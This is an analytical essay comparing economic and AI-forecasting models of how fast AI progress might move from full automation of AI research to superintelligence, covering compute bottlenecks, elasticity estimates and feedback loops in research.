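In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate how output and wages change if AI becomes able to do every task within a set time. They rank tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the amount of computation machines can handle per task grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Machines eventually take over all human tasks only if those tasks have a maximum difficulty, which machines then reach on a date that Korinek and Suh choose in advance.

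One scenario reaches full automation in 20 years and another in 5, because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. The share of tasks that machines can do rises by the same amount each year, and the general level of technology stays fixed. Output grows about ten times as fast as in a scenario resembling the past century, especially when full automation takes five years. If ordinary growth is about 2% a year, that means roughly 20%, which is below the 30% threshold.

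Growth after full automation is steady, as in GATE, at a rate that depends on how productive capital is and how willing people are to postpone consumption:

growth rate = (A − δ − impatience) / η

Here impatience is the rate at which people discount future well-being, and η measures how strongly they prefer to keep consumption even over time. With A at 0.4, and δ and impatience both at 0.05, output grows by 30% a year if η is 1 and by 15% if η is 2. Growth of 30% requires people to invest 87.5% of output. With the same machines and no technological progress, an economy that invested 20% of output would grow by only 3% a year.

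Wages may fall before machines can do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, in equivalent units, and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as automation continues. By the time machines can do 91%, so few tasks need people that a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. Full automation multiplies output by 11 in this example, but only by 2 if the economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labour.

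In one extension, output can become infinite in finite time if machines also automate enough of innovation. In another, growth can eventually stop because production depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals. The 5- and 20-year durations are assumptions in every case, so they are not evidence of when AGI will arrive or how soon superintelligence would follow.

### How a slow task limits total output

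Suppose making a product takes two equally important tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output Y depends on the amounts of the two tasks, X₁ and X₂, as follows:

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

If both amounts are 1, output is 1. If AI makes the first task infinitely productive, 1/X₁ falls to zero and output rises to 2. If everyone who used to do the first task moves to the second, X₂ doubles and output rises to 4. It can't rise further until someone improves the second task.

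The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Davidson's best guess in his Full Takeoff Model corresponds to about 0.67.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output if freed workers stay idle | Increase if they move to the other task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 8 times |

Economists call the slow tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 1% at their preferred elasticity, because software accounts for about 2% of the economy. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20%. These calculations hold output from all other tasks fixed, so they leave out what displaced workers could produce elsewhere.

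Computers provide some evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if computing couldn't easily replace the other things businesses need.

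The value of 0.3 is less certain. Jones and Tonetti base it on studies of how easily capital can replace labour across whole industries. Recent estimates range from about 0.4 to 0.7, and the average in a review of many earlier estimates is 0.3. They argue that the figure must be lower for individual tasks than for whole industries, because businesses can also automate more tasks. But these studies cover machines that could do only part of what people do, so they provide little evidence about AI that could do nearly all of it.

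### Decades of slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth changes as machines gradually take over production and research. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for research that improves the machines. The simulation assumes that the economy invests a fixed 20% of output in capital and that the population grows by 1% a year.

In one version, machines improve at the average pace for American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

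For the first 75 years of the slower version, growth is almost the same whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3% to people forever. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep the 3%. Economists therefore couldn't tell from statistics for the early decades of automation which path the economy was on.

Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, with their inputs, predicts that growth will eventually explode if machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. They estimate this rate at 1.7% for American business and about 4% for the computer industry. A small error in the estimate for American business could therefore change the long-run result, though probably not growth over the next few decades.

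The estimates of automation are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 81% of tasks in American business in 2023. Epoch AI's GATE starts with AI able to do 10% of tasks, but the figures are compatible because Jones and Tonetti count every kind of machine, including combine harvesters and lifts. They find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but this minimum would fall to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation were half their estimate.

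Jones and Tonetti's results have changed between drafts. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses a version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Coey attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a fastest scenario with 13% growth by 2040, compared with nearly 10% in the March draft. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

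The main weakness of these simulations as a guide to growth after AGI is that both versions extrapolate from earlier machines, which took over one task at a time, often after decades of work on each. AGI would be able to take over all the remaining cognitive tasks at about the same time, leaving physical work and slow adoption as the main weak links.

Powerful AI could be dangerous even if growth stayed slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. Nearly all of an economy's links must improve before growth speeds up, but someone could do great damage by using AI to break just one, for instance by hacking the financial system.

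### Six years from automated software research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest duration in this literature. Its model treats AI research separately from the rest of the economy and divides research into sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

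The two feedback loops can together accelerate growth even if neither could alone. For example, if feedback between research sectors provides 70% of the extra research needed to offset diminishing returns, and higher spending provides 40%, the total is 110% and growth accelerates. A model of software alone would include only part of this feedback and could wrongly predict that progress would slow down.

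A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. They disagree with Jones and Tonetti mainly about whether it will. In Jones and Tonetti's model, bottlenecks last for decades because automation spreads at a pace based on the past.

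The two durations also have different starting points. Jones and Tonetti's roughly forty years start from the economy of about 2020, so they include the time needed for AI to take over all software research. The six years start only after that has happened. Superintelligence could arrive well before output became infinite, so neither singularity gives a date for it.

The six-year figure depends on how strong the feedback loops are, which economists have yet to measure properly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future research the task of estimating when AI progress would keep accelerating with economic feedback included. It also calls for measuring the returns to research when the economy is not growing steadily. Most historical data come from periods of fairly steady growth, so they may be a poor guide to returns during an explosion.

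### Forecasts that don't assume AGI

Some well-known forecasts of AI's economic effects are far lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. Jones and Tonetti put his estimate for productivity growth at less than 0.1 percentage points a year. They also cite the economists Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over a decade, the two productivity estimates come to less than 1% and about 7%.

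Unlike the growth models, Acemoglu's forecast estimates how much AI will add to output over a particular decade, without assuming that AGI arrives during it. The forecast sets no starting level of AI ability and no growth rate to reach, so it gives no takeoff duration, and its low figure is not an estimate of a slow takeoff.

Acemoglu's forecast of a gain of less than 2% over a decade is plausible for AI that takes over a small part of the economy, and it is about the size of Jones and Tonetti's result for infinitely productive software. Korinek and Suh's scenario covers only five years, but it assumes that AI learns to do every human task. Accepting Acemoglu's forecast for a decade without AGI is therefore consistent with expecting growth of 20% a year in a decade with AGI.

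## The estimates compared over the same stretch of progress

The table gives the models' main results as published. Ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile unless the entry gives probabilities instead.

| Model | Starting point | Finishing point | Central estimate | Range | Does hardware grow? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years | Yes | Simulation |
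| Davidson's separate estimate | AGI | ASI | Under 1 year | None | Yes | Judgement |
| GATE | Automation begins | AI can do all tasks | Most tasks within 20 years | None | Yes | Simulation |
| AI 2027 forecast | Superhuman coder | ASI | 13 months | 3 months to over 70 years | No | Simulation |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's December 2025 inputs | Automated Coder | ASI | About 5 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 | Yes | Simulation |
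| Lifland's own view | Automated Coder | ASI | 2 years | 30% under 1 year; 80th percentile about 10 years | Yes | Judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden | ASARA | None | 57% chance of 3 years of progress in one | 18% chance of 10 years in one | No | Simulation |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | AI does all software research | Infinite output | Within 6 years | None | Yes | Simulation |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster version | Economy of about 2020 | Infinite income | About 40 years | None | Yes | Simulation |

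Some of these figures look very different but are compatible. Davidson's two estimates, for example, cover successive stretches of progress. Lifland's two rows cover the same stretch but differ because the second includes his adjustments to the simulation's results. The simulations also depend on judgement, since their developers guessed many of the inputs.

The stretch from full automation of AI research to ASI allows the most direct comparison. GATE and the growth models give no estimate for it because they don't include superintelligence. According to AI Futures Project, GATE and Davidson's simulation do continue past the full automation of AI research, but neither model's developers claim it is meant to model that period well. The other estimates need to be converted to this stretch.

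### Converting the durations

In the AI 2027 forecast, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is July 2027 and the median for ASI is April 2028, nine months later. But the gap between two median dates usually isn't the median time between the events. On AXRP, Lifland said his median dates for an Automated Coder and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years, because both stages have long tails of slow outcomes.

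Nine months is therefore probably too long. The calculation with a single value for each input gives 0.30 years from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher and 0.16 years from there to ASI, about five and a half months in total. This total is probably too short, for the same reason. The median implied by the forecast should lie between the two.

AI Futures Project's December 2025 text on its newer model gives no median for the stretch from automated research to ASI. That stretch is part of the longer one from an Automated Coder to ASI, so any simulation that completes the longer stretch within a given time also completes the shorter one within that time. With Lifland's inputs, the chance of getting from automated research to ASI is therefore at least 26% within a year and at least 43% within three years. In his own view, the chances are at least 30% and 60%, and the median is under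 two years. These figures predate the August 2026 revision of the model.

Davidson's estimate of under a year starts at AGI, which can't come before AI is able to do AI research. To cover the common stretch, we have to add the time between those two points, which he doesn't give. That time is probably short, because in his simulations software is already doubling about every ten weeks when AI is still a year away from being able to automate all cognitive tasks. A total of about a year seems a fair reading of his view.

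### Turning years of progress into a chance of ASI

Davidson and Houlden's results are harder to convert because their model has no endpoint. Doing so requires estimating how many years of progress separate automated research from ASI.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that each order of magnitude of effective compute could triple the number of copies of an AI, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raise its skill by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human professionals. He starts with the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best human. A millionfold increase in effective compute, or six orders of magnitude, would turn them into 20 million researchers working at 200 times human speed, with skill about six standard deviations above the best human's.

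That is roughly the level of a superintelligent AI researcher, which by definition must exceed an AI company's best few researchers by twice their lead over its median employee. Greenblatt puts that lead at about three standard deviations.

ASI is further away because AI Futures Project compares it with everyone in a profession. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median, and ASI must be twice that distance, or ten standard deviations, above the best person. In fields other than AI research, Greenblatt's AIs start about one standard deviation below the best person, so they would have to gain 11. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, that takes about nine orders of magnitude.

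Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold increase in effective compute as a year of progress, so six orders of magnitude equal six years and nine equal nine. Greenblatt assumes faster recent growth, about 15-fold a year, so he equates six orders of magnitude with five years.

Forethought states the probabilities for three and ten years of progress, 57% and 18%. For values in between, one can draw a straight line against the logarithm of the number of years, n:

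chance = 57% − 39% × ln(n/3) / ln(10/3)

A logarithmic scale makes sense because the one-year results depend largely on the initial speed-up, and Davidson and Houlden spread the probability of that speed-up evenly on such a scale. The formula gives a 35% chance of six years of total progress in one year. As a check, that much progress requires software to improve 12 times as fast as usual, and the initial speed-up is at least 12 in 35% of draws.

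| Finishing point | Source of the distance | Years of progress | Chance of that much progress in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Six OOMs at Greenblatt's rate of growth | 5 | 40% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Six OOMs at tenfold a year | 6 | 35% |
| ASI | Nine OOMs at tenfold a year | 9 | 21% |
| ASI | Davidson and Houlden's rough guess | 10 | 18% |

The estimate for ASI is therefore about 20%, but it depends heavily on the conversion. Greenblatt based his figure for skill partly on exam results, in which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Studies of brain size suggest two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four. At 2.4 standard deviations, twice Greenblatt's estimate, ASI would be 4.6 years of progress away, and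 the chance of making that much progress in a year would rise to 43%.

The starting points also differ, because ASARA's average skill is well below that of the near-best researchers Greenblatt starts with. Closing a gap of three standard deviations would take another 2.5 orders of magnitude, which would lower the chance of reaching a superintelligent researcher in a year from 35% to about 23%. Greenblatt describes the post as "more speculative and confusing" than his usual work, and warns that in some fields an AI six standard deviations better than the best person may not be much more effective.

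Forethought's probabilities also count any one-year period during the explosion, not just the year after ASARA arrives. This slightly overestimates the chance of ASI within a year of full automation, while the assumption of fixed hardware underestimates it.

Converting to a typical duration is even less reliable. If the earlier run with median inputs continues, it reaches five years of progress after 15 months and six years after about 26 months. The sixth year of progress takes about 11 months because software progress is slowing sharply by then. On fixed hardware, the run would need more than a million years to reach ten years of progress. Davidson and Houlden's median inputs therefore suggest a superintelligent AI researcher within one to three years, but no ASI without more chips if ASI is ten years of progress away.

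### The modellers' own comparisons

Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that the software intelligence explosion will be faster than the median in the AI 2027 forecast. AI Futures Project's newer model gives a 38% chance that takeoff will be at least as fast.

To translate the forecast into years of progress, Davidson and Houlden treated the superhuman coder as roughly equivalent to ASARA and used an earlier measure of Greenblatt's, based on rank. On this measure, moving from the 1,000th-best person in a field to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement, and the scale continues past the best person. They estimated that a superintelligent AI researcher is 100 million times further up the ranking than ASARA, equivalent to six orders of magnitude by Greenblatt's figures. In the forecast, AI covers that distance in eight months. They supposed that the remaining five months, from there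 to ASI, would add another four years of progress, for a total of ten years in 13 months. That is about as fast as the fastest fifth of their simulations.

The 38% starts from a superhuman coder, when people still choose the experiments, so it includes the time AI needs to take over that work. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts later, when AI already does all the research. The 38% also comes from simulations in which the company keeps adding chips, and it concerns the time to reach a defined level of skill rather than an amount of progress. The difference between 20% and 38% therefore doesn't measure how much the two models disagree about the same event.

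The starting point affects the estimate even within one model. With Lifland's inputs, the chance of reaching ASI within a year of an Automated Coder is 26%. The chance rises to 38% if the starting point is the more demanding superhuman coder and the window is roughly 13 months, the AI 2027 median.

### What the durations assume

All these estimates describe how fast AI could advance if developers went as fast as they could. Davidson, Houlden and AI Futures Project exclude deliberate slowdowns, and Greenblatt's estimate applies if people "try to go as fast as possible".

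A pause adds the same calendar time to a fast takeoff as to a slow one, so it lengthens the fast one proportionally more. A six-month safety review would extend a nine-month takeoff to 15 months, but a five-year takeoff only to five and a half years. A pause of a given length also postpones more research when progress is faster. In the last step of the AI 2027 forecast, a two-week pause would postpone about 23 years' worth of human research.

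Governments could cause much longer delays. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. That delay is longer than the gap between any two of the central estimates for the common stretch.

The estimates also depend on technical assumptions. AI 2027's takeoff estimate assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. If it arrived later, the company would probably have more chips, which could change the length of the takeoff. Trammell says existing models assume that companies can speed up research without limit by adding researchers. He argues that forecasts of the timing of an explosion are incomplete without an estimate of how quickly AI companies get better at dividing research among many AIs. If that ability improves more slowly than the AI workforce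 grows, the explosion will be slower than the models predict, or might not happen.

### Where the estimates meet and part

| Model | Central estimate, automated AI research to ASI | Chance of taking less than a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 forecast | 5.5 to 9 months | Over 50% |
| Davidson's separate estimate | About a year | Not given |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Under 2 years | At least 30% |
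| AI Futures Model, Lifland's December 2025 inputs | Under 5 years | At least 26% |
| Davidson and Houlden | No ASI without more hardware, if it is 10 years of progress away | About 20% |
| GATE | No answer | No answer |
| Economists' growth models | No answer | No answer |

Every estimate that yields a probability puts the chance of ASI within a year of automated AI research at about one in five or higher. The estimates for reaching a superintelligent AI researcher are closer together. Davidson and Houlden's results imply a 35% to 40% chance within a year, before adjusting for ASARA's lower starting skill. Greenblatt's median for the first year is six orders of magnitude, which implies about even odds. The FutureSearch forecasters whose estimates appear alongside the AI 2027 forecast expected this step to take a year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's central calculation puts it at under four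 months.

The estimates differ most on how long ASI could take if it doesn't arrive quickly. The AI 2027 forecast has the shortest central estimate, but at least a tenth of its simulations take more than 70 years, because software progress slows and the company never buys more chips. Lifland's own estimate allows for new hardware and gives only about a 20% chance that ASI will take more than ten years, even counting from an Automated Coder.

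## The assumptions that separate fast from slow estimates

The AI 2027 forecast's central calculation puts superintelligence about five and a half months after automated AI research, while Davidson and Houlden's model, with median inputs and fixed hardware, may never reach it. Much of the gap comes from how much each model assumes that AI progress speeds up further progress and that a shortage of compute slows research.

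### How strongly progress feeds on itself

The AI Futures Project compares its two forecasts by how long each doubling of the progress multiplier takes relative to the one before. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the AI Futures Model's median case of December 2025, each takes 1.2 times as long if research taste is the only thing improving.

Ten doublings raise the multiplier about a thousandfold. Together they take 3.2 times as long as the first doubling if the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is 0.7, and about 26 times as long if it is 1.2. If the first doubling takes two months, all ten take six and a half months at a ratio of 0.7 and more than four years at 1.2. The tenth doubling alone takes two or three days at 0.7 and ten months at 1.2.

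Neither ratio is exact. The AI 2027 forecast used 2.77 for r, the returns to software research, in one place and 1.56 in another, which give ratios of 0.64 and 0.78. Its central durations imply slightly slower acceleration than either value. During its three steps, the multiplier doubles every 63, 33 and 19 days on average, so each doubling takes roughly 0.8 times as long as the one before.

Davidson and Houlden's initial ratio of 0.97 refers to doublings of software. Converted to doublings of the multiplier, it is 0.89, which is the figure to compare with 0.7. The table shows the models on both scales. Its last column gives the time for ten doublings of the multiplier as a multiple of the time for the first.

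| Model and inputs | Returns to research | Ratio for the multiplier | Ratio for software | Ten doublings of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 forecast | 1.56 to 2.77 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 1.19 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 6 |
| AI Futures Model, Halstead, August 2026 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 7 |
| Davidson and Houlden, medians | 1.2, then falling | 0.89, then rising | 0.97, then rising | 9 |
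| AI Futures Model, Lifland, August 2026 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 14 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland, December 2025 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 26 |

For the AI Futures Model, returns to research means how fast taste improves divided by how fast ideas get harder to find. The August rows assume that ideas still get harder to find at the December rate. The software ratio for AI 2027 uses Davidson and Houlden's rule that the multiplier rises in proportion to software to the power of 0.3.

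The August inputs, which AI Futures Project revised partly because of new evidence on research taste, close much of the gap. Lifland's total falls by about half, and Kokotajlo's is only twice the AI 2027 figure. The AI Futures Model is also faster than its four rows suggest, because they leave out new chips and further gains from automated coding.

A single adjustment accounts for the difference between Davidson and Houlden's ratio and AI 2027's. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI estimates a halving time of nine months for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden attribute the gap between these two figures to algorithms that work only on bigger computers, which researchers with fixed hardware wouldn't have,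 and they cut r in proportion, from 3 to 1.7. Without that cut, their remaining step would give an r of about 2.1 instead of 1.2, and the ratio for the multiplier would be 0.7.

Davidson has since reconsidered the size of this effect in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He agrees that such algorithms weaken the case for an explosion, but thinks they weaken it only slightly if AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do. That would be a reason to trust high values of r calculated from the companies' own figures, but it helps less with the public data behind the 1.2. He calls on the companies to publish their figures.

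The models also start at different speeds. When AI takes over all AI research, the AI 2027 forecast has a multiplier of 25 on the pace of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden's median is 8, partly because the AI in their model is less skilled. If the ratio between successive doubling times were the same in both models, this difference alone would make the AI 2027 forecast about three times as fast.

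### Whether labour can replace experiments

On fixed hardware, AI could supply almost unlimited research labour, but the company would have no more chips for experiments. The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute describes how far one can make up for the other:

- **Near 0**, research needs the two in fixed proportions. If every idea needs its own experiment, a million extra researchers with no extra chips add nothing.
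- **Between 0 and 1**, extra researchers help, but progress can't exceed some maximum speed.
- **At exactly 1**, there is no maximum. Each doubling of labour speeds up research by the same percentage.
- **Above 1**, enough labour can replace compute altogether.

Forethought calculates the maximum speed for several values, assuming that labour and compute carry equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
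|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at 1, as does the simplified model that Kwa built for METR. The AI Futures Model uses about 0.87, but only for coding labour. Better research taste multiplies the number of useful experiments, so the elasticity doesn't limit its effect. The AI 2027 forecast uses guessed multipliers instead of an elasticity. With equal weights on labour and compute, its final multiplier of 2,000 would require an elasticity of at least 0.92, unless AI could also get far more out of each experiment.

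*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which software progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above 1, λ must exceed β, meaning that the gains from more research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it is exactly 1, labour's share of λ must exceed β, which is equivalent to r exceeding 1. With Davidson and Houlden's medians, the first condition holds comfortably (0.6 against 0.25) and the second only just (0.3 against 0.25).

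When the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, acceleration can last only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. This condition applies to the long run, however, and with an elasticity slightly below 1, software could improve by several orders of magnitude before the shortage of compute became severe.

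### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Their method assumes that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so a company that could easily replace staff with compute would have used far more compute per employee.

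In the initial estimate, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6% when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. This would mean that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, and these tests require more compute as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore measured research compute relative to the compute used for training. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, so they read it as roughly zero, which would mean that adding researchers is useless without also running more large experiments.

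The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

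The first elasticity estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but its own conditions make a lasting explosion implausible when the elasticity is below 1. Even so, the maximum speed at 0.89 is about 300 times today's, which a company might take a long time to approach.

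A few years of figures on how several AI companies divide their compute could replace the assumed third. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes such figures for its own compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a more direct approach, which is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group achieves.

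### The argument over compute bottlenecks

Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the argument relied on evidence from other industries. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, they argue, a software explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. They also point out that, of all software fields, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three to four times a year. And programmers have automated much of their own work over the decades, through libraries and then AI tools, without any explosion in research.

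Erdil and Barnett concede that this evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception. The matching growth rates suggest that experiments matter, but they don't measure how easily labour could replace them. The evidence from the history of programming comes from tools that did only part of the job, while people still had to do the rest.

Davidson replies in Forethought's note that an elasticity taken from manufacturing implies an absurdly low speed limit. With an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress only about sixfold. He thinks they could do much better by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every piece of code. A washing-machine factory with too many workers has no comparable options. The manufacturing studies also compare labour-to-capital ratios that differ by about a factor of two,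 and they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

Davidson's other main argument is that chips limit experiments less than they seem to, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and those still take as much compute. Davidson points out that the number of these the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence about what would happen if hardware were fixed, since researchers' total compute grew enormously over that decade.

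Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that in this range a shortage of compute would matter only late in an explosion. The formula suggests it could matter earlier. With a thousand times as much labour, research goes 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 but only 10 times as fast at 0.83. With 100,000 times as much labour, it goes 316 and 20 times as fast, respectively. Even the threefold difference at a thousand times the labour is enough to turn four months of progress into a year.

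Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden's later simulation, which sets the elasticity at 1, implies a chance of about 40% for the same amount of progress, close to the top of Davidson's earlier range.

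Inputs other than experiment compute could also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the compute for running AI researchers, the compute for training new models and the supply of data as separate possible bottlenecks, so a single elasticity between labour and compute can't represent them all.

### Chips, training runs and the limits of software

| Model | Hardware during takeoff | Time spent on training runs | Limit on software |
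|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Grows, and AI speeds up the growth | Left out | Physical limits |
| GATE | Grows with investment | No separate delay; one-year steps | 4 OOMs above the 2025 level |
| AI 2027 forecast | Fixed | Left out | No set ceiling; returns worsen in the last step |
| AI Futures Model | Grows on a preset path | Included since August 2026 | Cap on research taste |
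| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed | In one variant, with no minimum | 6 to 16 OOMs after AI automates research |

Growth in hardware matters more the longer takeoff lasts. Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold a year, the top of Erdil and Barnett's range for experiment compute. Each year it can then run four times as many AI researchers and experiments as the year before. Under Davidson and Houlden's exponents, this makes research at a given level of software 2.3 times as fast after one year and 64 times as fast after five. Assuming fixed hardware therefore lengthens a six-month takeoff only a little, but it can stretch a five-year takeoff to many decades.

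Training time, by contrast, matters most in fast takeoffs, but its effect is small in Davidson and Houlden's variant. If the pace of research would otherwise double with every five doublings of software, shortening the training runs means it doubles with every six instead, and twenty doublings of software take about 14% longer.

A hard minimum on training time would be much more restrictive. If training a new model always took at least three months, the company in the AI 2027 forecast could train only one during the second step, which lasts less than four months, and none during the last step, which lasts 58 days. To keep to the forecast's schedule, the company would have to make most of its gains by improving models it had already trained.

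Software improvements alone can produce superintelligence only if the ceiling on them is high enough. The conversion based on Greenblatt's figures puts ASI about nine orders of magnitude beyond automated research. Forethought's model draws the ceiling uniformly from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so it is below nine in 30% of simulations. In those runs, software alone would not reach ASI whatever the initial speed-up or value of r. But the distance to ASI and the range for the ceiling are both largely guesses.

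### Recent measurements of software progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast AI software was improving before AI did much of the research. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. It then compares models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in a family share the same training methods and differ mainly in compute, so the comparison shows how much capability compute alone adds. The paper attributes the remaining improvement in the best models to software.

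On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The range runs from no improvement to 50-fold, largely because estimates of how much compute adds differ across the three families.

At this estimated sixfold annual gain, training efficiency doubles every 4.6 months, while Davidson and Houlden assume that the first doubling takes six months. Using the faster pace would shorten every duration in their model by about a quarter.

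The estimate alone isn't enough to calculate r, which also depends on how much research produced the gain. Ho and Whitfill's r of 0.96 for OpenAI assumed that efficiency tripled each year. With the same inputs, r would be about 1.6 for a sixfold annual gain and 3.4 for a 50-fold gain. Ho and Whitfill think fixed experiment compute might cut r by two thirds, which would lower 1.6 to about 0.5. The measured pace of software progress is too uncertain to show whether it would accelerate.

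Progress in AI capabilities has already sped up once, for a reason that had little to do with AI doing research. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress almost doubled around April 2024, although their method also detects an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases without one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems step by step.

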